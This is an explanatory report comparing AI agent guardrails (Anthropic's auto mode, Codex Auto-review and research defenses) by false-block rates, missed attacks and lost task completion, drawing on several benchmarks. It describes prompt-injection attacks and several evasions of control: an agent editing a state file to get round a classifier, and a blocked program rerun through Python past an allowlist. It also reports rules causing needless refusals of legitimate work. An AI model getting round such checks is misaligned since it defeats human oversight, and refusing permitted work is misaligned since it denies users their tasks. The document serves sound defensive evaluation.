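Anthropic's August 2026 post gives newer figures for missed dangerous actions but none for false blocks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also reports that, in its study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Neither result shows whether the strengthened classifier blocks more harmless calls than the March version did.

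Some rules have loosened since March, when the block list included uploading code directly to a repository's main branch. The current settings allow uploads to most branches of the working repository, including the main one, although the classifier still checks their contents. The March rate of 0.4% is for a classifier that had different rules and less information than the current one, so today's rate could be higher or lower.

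In an outside test from October 2026, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with its own rules and prompt, but with gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Any false-positive rate from that test applies only to that combination of models, so it doesn't establish auto mode's rate in everyday use.

### Denials at Gusto

The customer team mentioned earlier, which found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, works at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses. Its count starts in mid-May 2026. Anthropic cites the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful "without dragging on legitimate tasks", but the figure can't show that because Gusto didn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

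It also doesn't contradict the 0.4% rate. At that rate, a session with 26 screened calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, by the formula given earlier and assuming independent errors. The 10% figure would be the same whether all of Gusto's denials were mistakes or nearly all were correct.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, said that when auto mode stopped him, the agent really had drifted from his request. This suggests that those denials were correct, but it is weak evidence about the others because it is one person's account in an article promoting the product.

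Gusto could split its figure by having someone read the denied calls. Claude Code's list of recent denials would help, but it leaves out calls stopped because the classifier gave no usable answer, so a count from the list alone would be too low.

### How Codex Auto-review works

Codex uses a sandbox for most of what Claude Code handles with allowlists. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands without network access. It has to ask before doing more. According to OpenAI's documentation, the requests that go to the reviewer include running a command outside the sandbox, using a blocked network connection, opening a new website, and making app or tool calls that need approval.

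The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that only decides whether the requested action should run. In April 2026 it used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. Its instructions are to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords, weakening security and destroying data. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

Auto-review gives its reviewer more information than auto mode gives its classifier. The reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the `abc123` example, the reviewer could check the list of jobs to confirm where the name came from. Seeing tool outputs also exposes the reviewer to any text an attacker has put in them.

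### OpenAI's figures

In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions described earlier, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that these ratios depend on how Codex is used and on the sandbox settings.

In a sample of internal Codex work from March 2026, Auto-review accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved and denied the other 0.9%. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size, so the uncertainty in this rate is unknown. The snapshot is based on the same rate, which gives 6 or 7 denials in 720 requests, so it isn't separate evidence of how often Auto-review denies requests.

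The 0.9% isn't a false-positive rate, because users approve some dangerous requests too. If 0.5% of the approved requests were dangerous and the reviewer denied nine in ten of those, these correct denials would account for half of the 0.9%, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.45%.

The true rate could also be higher than 0.9%. The sample leaves out harmless requests that users refused, perhaps because they didn't understand the command or had changed their minds. These requests may look more suspicious than average, so the reviewer may deny more of them. The 99.1% figure measures how often the reviewer agrees with users who approved an action. That is still useful, since users will probably be annoyed when the reviewer denies an action they would have approved, even if the denial was right.

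OpenAI measured missed dangers mostly with synthetic cases, because its internal work contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and missed 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside systems. When the researchers added other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletion, the denial rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because the harm wasn't serious enough.

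OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate is hard to compare with the 17% for Anthropic's auto mode, because OpenAI invented its overeager cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Anthropic also had only 52 real cases, so its interval runs from 9% to 30%, which includes OpenAI's figure.

Auto-review did less well against prompt injection in a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Anthropic reports that 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. That is a reduction of about two-thirds, much less than a 99.3% catch rate might suggest. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the Claude result mostly reflects the models rather than auto mode. The published results don't include a false-positive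 rate for Auto-review or auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

The companies' figures are shares of different totals:

| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 0.4% | Harmless calls blocked after both stages | Harmless calls in a sample from Anthropic employees |
| Auto mode at Gusto, about 10% | Sessions with at least one denial, right or wrong | Sessions at one customer |
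| Auto-review, 0.9% | Denied requests | Requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
| Auto-review, 0.07% | Denied actions, right or wrong | All actions, including those inside the sandbox |

Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include the ones that skip the classifier, so it's unclear whether auto mode or Codex makes fewer false blocks. If all the calls were screened, the closest figure for Codex is 0.9%, and auto mode appears to make fewer than half as many false blocks. If they include calls that skip review, the closest figure for Codex is 0.07%, and auto mode appears to make nearly six times as many.

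Even rates per reviewed call would be hard to compare. The Codex sandbox handles routine local commands before they reach the reviewer, so the reviewer gets a higher proportion of unusual requests. Auto mode's classifier gets every shell command that no rule has already allowed, and many of these are easy to clear. The classifier could therefore have a lower error rate than the reviewer even if it would make more errors on the same calls.

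For a user, the number of false blocks in a day's work probably matters more than either rate. If Anthropic's 0.4% applies only to screened calls, auto mode would have to screen no more than about 18% of all calls to match the 7 denials per 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Anthropic says most calls skip the classifier but doesn't give the share.

A guardrail's false-positive rate can rise while its users are interrupted less often. OpenAI advises users with too many reviews to widen the sandbox with narrow permissions, such as for a scratch folder or the command `cargo test`. If a reviewer gets 1,000 harmless requests and wrongly denies 9, its false-positive rate is 0.9%. If the wider sandbox then allows 500 of the easiest requests without review, including one of those 9, the reviewer wrongly denies 8 of the remaining 500, and its rate rises to 1.6%.

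### A test with ambiguous requests

The everyday figures come from samples in which most decisions were probably easy. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on hard ones in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is fairly clear but the limits of what they have permitted are not.

The requests are to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each of these four kinds has 32 versions, which vary in how directly the user asks, how many items the wording could match and how risky the environment is. For example, one version is "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", and a vaguer one is "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

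A fixed rule determines which items the agent may change. A job's ticket number, owner and environment must all match the request. Each environment also contains very similar items that the agent must leave alone, such as another person's job for the same ticket.

The researchers ran each request once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, using simulated commands in isolated containers. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each one by comparing it with the rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

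| Actions | Authorized actions blocked | FPR | Unauthorized actions let through | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 of 111 | 19.8% | 115 of 142 | 81.0% |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 22 of 69 | 31.9% | 64 of 91 | 70.3% |
| Low-risk environment | 6 of 65 | 9.2% | 59 of 67 | 88.1% |
| High-risk environment | 16 of 46 | 34.8% | 56 of 75 | 74.7% |

Different denominators also explain the gap between the first two rows. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, and those edits skip the classifier. The classifier can't falsely block them, so including them lowers the false-positive rate. Including them also raises the miss rate, because 51 of the edits were unauthorized and all of them went through.

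Thirteen of the 22 false blocks came from restarting services, mostly in production, where real customers would be affected. Ji and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 29.5% for this task, but they divide by all 44 actions; dividing by the 40 authorized ones gives 32.5%. The count is somewhat inflated because the agent often responded to a block by retrying the services one at a time, and each new block was counted separately.

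The agent still completed slightly more tasks safely with auto mode (32.8%) than without it (29.7%), a difference of four tasks out of 128. With only one run per request, a difference that small could be chance.

### Why ambiguous requests give such different rates

A false-positive rate depends on the mix of easy and hard calls. Suppose one in 100 harmless calls in everyday use were as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and the classifier blocked 31.9% of them. Those calls alone would produce an overall rate of about 0.32%, which is most of Anthropic's 0.4%. The same classifier could therefore have both published rates, and Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's.

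The requests are hard for auto mode in particular because the classifier would often need the list of jobs and owners to determine whether a job belongs to the user, and Claude Code removes the tool output containing that list from the classifier's input. Without the list, the classifier may have to rely on cues such as the word "prod" in a name or the number of items in a command. The miss rates fit this explanation. The classifier missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it used the broadest wording, although some of that difference comes from the mix of tasks.

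Ji and colleagues also define authorization more broadly than Anthropic does. Under their rule, saying that a job "could use attention" authorizes the agent to cancel it. Anthropic's instructions require a clearer request, and its list of actions that auto mode should block includes a case where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent guessed which job was meant. Anthropic may therefore consider some of the 22 false blocks correct, but the published results don't show how many.

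The 81.0% miss rate depends partly on the simulation. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited the file that stored the simulated system's state. On many real systems, editing a local file wouldn't cancel a job or delete anything from cloud storage. Teams that control their infrastructure through files in the project folder do face this problem, but the benchmark can't show how common it is.

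Anthropic's sample is better evidence of how often auto mode interrupts ordinary coding, at least among Anthropic's own employees, while AmPermBench better shows where false blocks are likely to occur, namely in work on production systems and in requests that don't specify the target. Other teams can't assume that either source's rate applies to them.

Everyday figures may also be low because users keep some of the hardest work away from the guardrail. Anthropic reports that Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand, so Gusto's 10% doesn't include that work. A team that kept auto mode on for such work would probably have more false blocks than the everyday figures suggest.

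## Lost task completion in controlled tests

Researchers measure how much work a guardrail costs by giving the same agent the same legitimate tasks with and without it. The loss is the difference in benign task completion:

Loss = completion without the guardrail − completion with it

For example, if an agent finishes 47 of 50 tasks without a guardrail and 38 with one, its completion rate drops from 94% to 76%, a loss of 18 percentage points.

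Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a small drop in task completion may be due to chance. Many of the tests below have about 50 tasks in each condition. With that many tasks and completion near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points if the runs are independent.

How to interpret a drop in task completion depends on whether the test includes an attack. If it doesn't, every task lost to the guardrail is a loss with no security benefit. When there is an attack, the guardrail may save tasks that the attack would have spoiled, or block useful work along with the attack, and the completion rate combines these effects.

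### Household tasks with no attack

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* provides the simplest example of false blocks causing lost tasks. It ran 300 safe household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o planning the actions. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 64.77% of them. The false positive rate (FPR) in this study is the share of safe tasks that the guardrail interrupts.

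Completion would equal 64.77% × (1 − FPR) if every false block ended its task and if tasks the agent would have finished were as likely to be blocked as tasks it would have failed. The table compares that prediction with the published results. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before it happens, and the other guardrails check the agent's plan.

| Guardrail | FPR | Predicted completion | Observed completion |
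|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 3.36% | 62.6% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 11.71% | 57.2% | 57.86% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 19.40% | 52.2% | 50.50% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.67% | 50.7% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 31.10% | 44.6% | 45.82% |
| RoboSafe | 91.00% | 5.8% | 11.33% |

The prediction is within 2.3 points for every guardrail except RoboSafe, so in this setting a false block nearly always makes the agent fail the whole task. RoboSafe does better than predicted because it can propose a corrected action instead of only stopping the agent. It let 27 of the 300 tasks run without interruption, but the agent completed 34, so the agent finished at least 7 tasks despite being interrupted.

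RoboSafe also gave the best protection. Under attack, harmful instructions led to harm in the simulator 5.75% of the time with RoboSafe, compared with 47.74% for the unguarded agent. AgentSpec, which barely reduced task completion, only lowered the rate to 35.55%.

But more false blocks didn't always bring more safety. When the text-only Llama Guard read the user's instruction, it interrupted 2.68% of safe tasks, and 20.10% of attacks caused harm. When it read the agent's plan instead, it interrupted about eight times as many safe tasks (21.67%), and attacks caused harm at about the same rate (21.18%). One possible reason is that plans, like tool calls, look quite unlike chat text. Checking the instruction worked here because all the attacks arrived there, but this check would not catch an attack that the agent encountered later in a web page or file.

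### Three guardrails on the same professional tasks

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, compared three runtime defenses that look for different signs of trouble:

- AIRGuard checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes the action, its target and its expected effect. Text that the agent has read can inform its work but can't authorize anything. AIRGuard may send a doubtful call for inspection, run it in a sandbox, ask the user or block it.
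- ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decision.
- MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked. If the agent proposes a similar call anyway, the idea probably came from something it read, which suggests a planted instruction.

The main test, DTAP-150, has 50 legitimate tasks and 100 malicious ones in coding, file management, finance, law and telecommunications. The agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. On the 50 legitimate tasks, completion was as follows:

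| Agent model | No guardrail | AIRGuard | ARGUS | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 76% | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 72% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 75% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 90% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

AIRGuard reduced task completion by 11 to 18 points, while ARGUS and MELON reduced it by 26 to 52. With Haiku, ARGUS and MELON gave little or no more protection than AIRGuard. Attacks succeeded in 18% of malicious tasks with no guardrail, 6% with AIRGuard, 4% with ARGUS and 5% with MELON.

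The tradeoff was worse with Sonnet, where only 7% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. AIRGuard reduced that to 1%, but the agent completed 9 fewer of the 50 legitimate tasks. With MELON, the attack success rate stayed at 7% and the agent completed 24 fewer legitimate tasks.

AIRGuard's developers ran these comparisons themselves and might have configured the competing defenses less well than those defenses' creators would. The sample is also small, so the 24-point gap between AIRGuard and ARGUS for Haiku has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 42 points. But the three defenses ranked in the same order with all four models, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

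Much of the loss occurred in runs with no obvious sign of over-blocking. Qin and colleagues used a language model judge to count the legitimate runs that contained a clear overreaction, such as refusing the task or calling it malicious. With GPT-5.4-mini, ARGUS lowered task completion by 26 points, but the judge flagged no clear overreactions. With Haiku, ARGUS lowered completion by 42 points, and the judge flagged 18% of runs. A guardrail can apparently prevent a task from being completed without producing anything that looks like a refusal, so an evaluator who counts only refusals will miss much of the loss.

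Adding AIRGuard's policy to GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it left task completion at 86%, but only reduced attack success from 22% to 17%. Enforcing the policy reduced attack success to 4% and completion to 75%. Completion fell because calls were blocked, not because the policy made the agent more cautious.

The same defenses reduced task completion far less on AgentTrap, a benchmark of packaged skills and helper scripts that an agent uses in a workspace. On its 50 legitimate tasks, AIRGuard lowered completion by at most 4 points and ARGUS by at most 6.5. MELON lowered Haiku's completion by 2 points, compared with 52 on DTAP-150, and Sonnet did slightly better with MELON than without it. A developer who tested MELON only on AgentTrap would reasonably conclude that it has almost no effect on task completion.

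### Why simple tasks hide the loss

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, from the request alone. A defense can fix that plan at the start and forbid any other action, and the task will still succeed.

Suppose the bank replies that the payment needs a one-time password, which it has just emailed to the user. The agent has to open the inbox, find the password and enter it. These steps weren't in the original plan, and the instruction to take them came from the bank rather than the user. A defense designed to guard against outside instructions may have trouble distinguishing the bank's message from an attack.

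Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). A guardrail that made an agent fail all 6 without affecting the others would lower completion on AgentDojo by at most 6.2 percentage points. On a benchmark where every task needs replanning, the same guardrail would reduce completion to zero.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life. Each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a website, email or other outside source. The tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, with an average of 7.10 steps instead of 3.49, and they offer the agent more tools (33 on average instead of 20).

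Longer tasks lose more to false blocks, even at the same FPR per call. If a guardrail had a 5% FPR per call and screened every step, the chance of at least one false block, using the formula given earlier, would be 16% for an average AgentDojo task and 31% for an average AgentDyn task.

Li and colleagues tested nine defenses with GPT-4o as the agent. Some of them add text to the prompt or filter what tools return, so they aren't strictly action guardrails, but the comparison shows where each approach reduces task completion.

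| Defense | How it works | Completion, no attack | Completion, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters tool output | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters tool output | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
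| ProtectAI | Filters tool output | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the allowed tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every defense that brought attack success below 5% also lowered task completion by at least 23 percentage points. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request, such as email for a shopping task, so the agent couldn't get its password. CaMeL couldn't add a step to a program it had already written. Progent could change its permissions, but with so many tools it often set them wrongly, and over a long task these mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful.

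PIGuard and ProtectAI failed because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from planted ones. Mozilla.ai recommended PIGuard as effective and permissive, but here it reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than four-fifths.

CaMeL's perfect security score means little, because an agent that completes no tasks won't complete an attacker's either. Some individual successes elsewhere are doubtful for the same reason. In one malicious AgentTrap case, the agent was supposed to avoid producing a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked one ordinary read of a supplier file and allowed seven other reads, and the agent never produced a ranking. Qin and colleagues count this as a successful defense, although the guard seems to have interrupted the work without detecting the attack.

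Tests with and without an attack need separate figures because some losses appear only under attack. PromptGuard2 did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, completion fell to 20.8%, because the filter discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed, when it detected a planted instruction.

The strict defenses also caused large losses with better agents than GPT-4o, which is an old model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks with no defense, 13.3% with PIGuard and none with Tool Filter. StepGuard caused a much smaller loss with a newer Qwen agent, so large losses aren't inevitable on these tasks.

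Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise tended to stop and ask. Their figures therefore don't measure how much of the lost work asking the user would have saved. Some of the researchers also helped develop PIGuard and DRIFT, two of the defenses they tested, which may have influenced the results. DRIFT kept the most work among the defenses that stopped nearly all attacks, but PIGuard's poor result suggests that the benchmark doesn't simply favor its creators' tools.

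### Why scores from different models cannot be ranked

AIRGuard's 76% with Haiku and DRIFT's 30% with GPT-4o come from tests with different agents, tasks and unguarded completion rates, so they don't show that AIRGuard interferes less with harmless tasks.

Percentage-point losses can mislead even on the same benchmark. On AgentDyn, Llama 3.3 70B completes only 10% of tasks without a defense, so no defense can lower its completion rate by more than 10 points. Progent lowered the rate by 6.7 points for Llama, 26.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.7 for GPT-4o. Llama's drop was the smallest in points, but it lost two-thirds of the tasks it had completed unguarded, while Gemini lost only about half. Measuring the loss as a share of unguarded completion helps, though Llama's share is based on a drop from 6 tasks to 2.

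A defense can also change the agent itself. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions, completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that the training preserves usefulness. But it would be surprising if security training alone caused a fivefold improvement, and the test compares two models rather than one agent with and without a guardrail.

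The most informative comparison changes only the guardrail and keeps the model, tasks and harness the same. The *AIRGuard* experiments repeated this comparison with several models, which shows whether the result depends on the model.

### Turning on security settings while under attack

Coding harnesses have their own security settings, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning them on in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran 23 tasks in six harnesses, all with GLM-5.2 as the agent, for a total of 2,500 runs. They changed one setting at a time.

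Every run contained an attack, such as misleading maintenance notes that presented an unauthorized action as a required step. The researchers also measured usefulness by the share of checks that passed, not the share of tasks the agent finished. A single task might have one check that the code works and another that the agent installed the right package.

| Setting turned on | Task checks passed, off → on | Change in points | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on |
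|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | −34.0 | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | −24.5 | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Project trust | 100% → 80.0% | −20.0 | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 85.0% → 83.1% | −1.9 | 26.7% → 23.3% |
| Command allowlist | 99.2% → 97.7% | −1.5 | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Path restriction | 81.6% → 81.9% | +0.3 | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| MCP permissions | 73.3% → 73.9% | +0.5 | 82.2% → 54.2% |
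| Command denylist | 94.6% → 99.8% | +5.2 | 41.7% → 1.3% |

Each setting had its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the settings. Some rows also cover fewer than six harnesses. The denylist result comes from four, and the filter result from one.

The 24.5-point drop under network isolation understates the damage. Of the 660 task checks, 480 concerned local code, and the agents passed 437 of those without isolation and 436 with it. Of the 180 checks that needed the network, they passed 163 without isolation and 2 with it. When repairing a project's dependencies, for instance, Claude Code's score fell only from 96% to 76% because the code still worked, even though the agent couldn't install the packages, which was part of the task. If both network tasks had at least one check that needed the network, no more than 2 of the 120 isolated runs met every requirement.

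Read-only mode failed for a similar reason. Of the 367 checks lost in this mode, 347 required the agent to save a change. These may not count as false blocks, since a user who turns on read-only mode has presumably withdrawn permission to edit. The result mainly shows that the setting didn't suit the tasks, not that a guardrail misjudged any particular call.

The project-trust setting, which limits the instructions and programs that an agent accepts from a repository, lowered task completion by an average of 20 points across the five harnesses, but for a different reason. Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs after the researchers marked the project as untrusted. The other four harnesses passed every task check with the setting on, so the average doesn't reflect the loss on any single harness.

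More than half of the denylist's gain (15 of 29 checks) came from blocking an attack. In some runs with the list off, the agent followed malicious instructions and copied a secret signing key, which spoiled the report it was writing for the user. With the list on, the harness blocked the copying and the report passed its checks. The denylist couldn't have made this part of its gain in a test with no attack.

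### Automatic approval and optional protections

The ninth setting, automatic approval, works in the opposite direction by removing the review that a harness would otherwise require before certain actions. In the runs with review, another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered each permission request in place of the user. The comparison therefore measures how much task completion is lost to a model reviewer, which is similar to the guardrails in the previous section.

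Removing the review raised the share of task checks passed from 77.1% to 95.4%, and raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. The averages hide large differences between harnesses:

| Harness | Task checks passed, reviewed | Task checks passed, automatic | Attack success, reviewed | Attack success, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 95.4% | 96.2% | 81.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Code | 94.6% | 93.8% | 43.3% | 100% |
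| Gemini CLI | 94.6% | 96.9% | 3.3% | 100% |
| gptme | 66.9% | 97.7% | 45.0% | 100% |
| GitHub Copilot | 60.8% | 93.1% | 1.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code | 50.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

The agent, reviewer and tasks were the same throughout, but under review Qwen Code lost nearly half of its task checks and Gemini CLI lost almost none. The review stopped nearly all attacks in both harnesses. Harnesses differ in which actions they send for review and how they report refusals to the agent, and these details may matter as much as the reviewer's judgment. The sample is only two tasks with ten runs each, so Gemini CLI's result needs a wider test before anyone relies on it. Human reviewers would also approve and refuse different requests than Qwen3.8-27B did.

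These losses don't affect all users equally, because many protections are off until someone turns them on. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 combinations, and in 109 of those the user has to enable it. Read-only mode is optional in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it, so in those 30 its 34-point loss affects only people who choose it.

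Automatic approval is also optional in 26 of the 30 harnesses where the researchers confirmed it. In those 26, the safer behavior is the default, and users who want to avoid review have to turn the protection off. The survey is less informative about closed-source products, because public evidence didn't settle the question in 69 of their 130 combinations.

### Guidance that prevents mistakes but causes refusals

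Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tried to prevent bad actions with instructions instead of blocks. They derived 15 conditional rules from 461 records of coding agents going wrong. One rule tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. The agent loads the rules that fit its current work, but it can ignore them, so the rules aren't an action guardrail in the strict sense.

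The test used Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks in a single code repository. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained one deliberate problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, along with legitimate work that the agent should still complete.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
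|---|---|---|
| Some improper action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Some legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% |

A run counted as fully successful if the agent took no improper action, responded correctly to the deliberately introduced problem and completed all the remaining work. The rules raised the share of fully successful runs by 13.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 21.7), so they made the agent more useful overall by this standard.

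The 7-point drop in legitimate work was not statistically significant (p = 0.199), which means that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five if the rules had no effect. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss.

The evidence that the rules caused some harm is clearer. The agent needlessly refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs with the rules and in none without them, a difference that chance can't easily explain. Reviewers who examined the rules' effect in each run found 55 in which the agent left legitimate work undone because of them. In 29 of those, the rules also prevented an improper action, but the agent then gave up on work it could still have done safely.

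The reviewers could see which runs used the rules because the rules appeared in the records. That might have influenced their judgments, although three of them worked independently and agreed closely. The results come from tasks with a built-in problem, so the rules might cause more or fewer needless refusals in ordinary work.

### Can a guardrail avoid the loss?

A symbolic guardrail checks an agent's calls against explicit rules that ordinary code can evaluate, instead of relying on a model's judgment. Code applies a rule the same way every time, so if the rules forbid only actions that no legitimate task needs, the guardrail can improve safety without reducing task completion.

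Some of the results above support this. Codex CLI's path restriction, which stops the agent from writing outside the project folder, reduced attack success from 100% to zero, and the share of task checks passed rose from 82.2% to 83.6%. The commit guards in the earlier database test were all symbolic too. Zheng and colleagues report that the predicate guard, which checked the actual safety conditions, led to a safe and complete result in 74.4% of decisions, compared with 38.1% for the version guard and 29.0% for the guard that reacted to any change in the system.

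The same results show that an explicit rule can still be wrong for the task. Network isolation is one such rule, and it caused one of the largest losses in task completion in the harness tests. The attack and the legitimate installation both needed the package registry, so a rule about network access could only allow both or block both. A denylist worked better because the legitimate work didn't need the dangerous commands, such as deleting a database table.

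Formal methods don't guarantee precision either. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precisely stated rules, caught most attacks but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the runs were recorded, that figure doesn't show how many tasks an agent would have lost if each alarm had stopped it. But if a false alarm usually ended the task, as in the household tests, the loss of harmless tasks would be severe.

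The claim that guardrails can make agents safe without reducing task completion is therefore most plausible when developers know in advance what the agent's tasks require, code can distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones, and the guardrail has current, trustworthy facts. A customer-service agent that issues refunds under a written policy could meet these conditions. A general coding agent often won't, because its users ask for things that nobody specified in advance.

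The rule also has to cover every route to the forbidden action, or it will preserve the agent's work without providing much safety. Claude Code's path restriction did not reduce the number of task checks passed, but attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time with or without it. In another test, Qwen Code's command allowlist rejected a malicious checking program, and the agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. The run passed all its task checks, and all three parts of the attack succeeded. Removing Python from the list would close that route but also stop every legitimate task that needs to run Python code.

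## What happens after a call is blocked

In the household simulator, one false block nearly always made the agent fail the whole task. According to Anthropic, a false block in Claude Code leads to a single retry. The difference is partly due to what the harness does after the guardrail stops a call. The harness can end the task, return a denial with or without reasons, or hand the decision to a person.

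### One false block, four responses

The command in the earlier example, `make clean && make`, would remove a project's old build files and recompile it. Suppose the command is harmless, but the guardrail blocks it because it can't determine what the command will delete.

- **End the task.** The agent stops. The project stays uncompiled, and any later steps in the request, such as running the tests, don't happen either. The user has to notice and start again.
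- **Return a bare denial.** The agent learns only that the command did not run. It may send the same command again and get the same answer, or guess at a different one.
- **Return a denial with reasons.** The agent learns that the deletion was the problem. It can leave the old files alone and compile into a new, empty folder, which gives the user a fresh build but not the cleanup.
- **Ask a person.** The user reads the command and approves it, and it runs as written. The delay is a few seconds if the user is at the keyboard and could be a whole night if not.

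The false-positive rate counts one error in each case, although the user's loss ranges from a few seconds to the entire task.

### Ending the task or correcting the agent

Meta's open-source guardrail framework either halts the agent or lets it retry, depending on which component raises the alarm. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, an AI travel agent reads a poisoned review page and starts to summarize the user's chat history for an attacker. AlignmentCheck, which monitors the agent's reasoning, halts the run as soon as it detects that the goal has changed. In the second, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular post. CodeShield rejects the code but lets the agent revise and resubmit it until it passes.

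Stopping an agent makes sense when an attacker controls it, because it may not be safe to let it continue, while an agent that copied bad code can fix the code. But a false alarm from AlignmentCheck ends a legitimate task.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two responses using the same guard model, TS-Guard. In one setup, TS-Guard was placed inside LlamaFirewall, which ended the run when the guard raised an alarm. In the other, TS-Flow, the agent received the guard's analysis and could revise its plan. The tests used AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which puts the attacker's text either in the user's request (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

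| Test and agent model | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, run ended | Completion, feedback | Attack success, run ended | Attack success, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ASB direct, GPT-4o | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| ASB direct, Qwen2.5-14B | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
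| ASB indirect, GPT-4o | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| ASB indirect, Qwen2.5-14B | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

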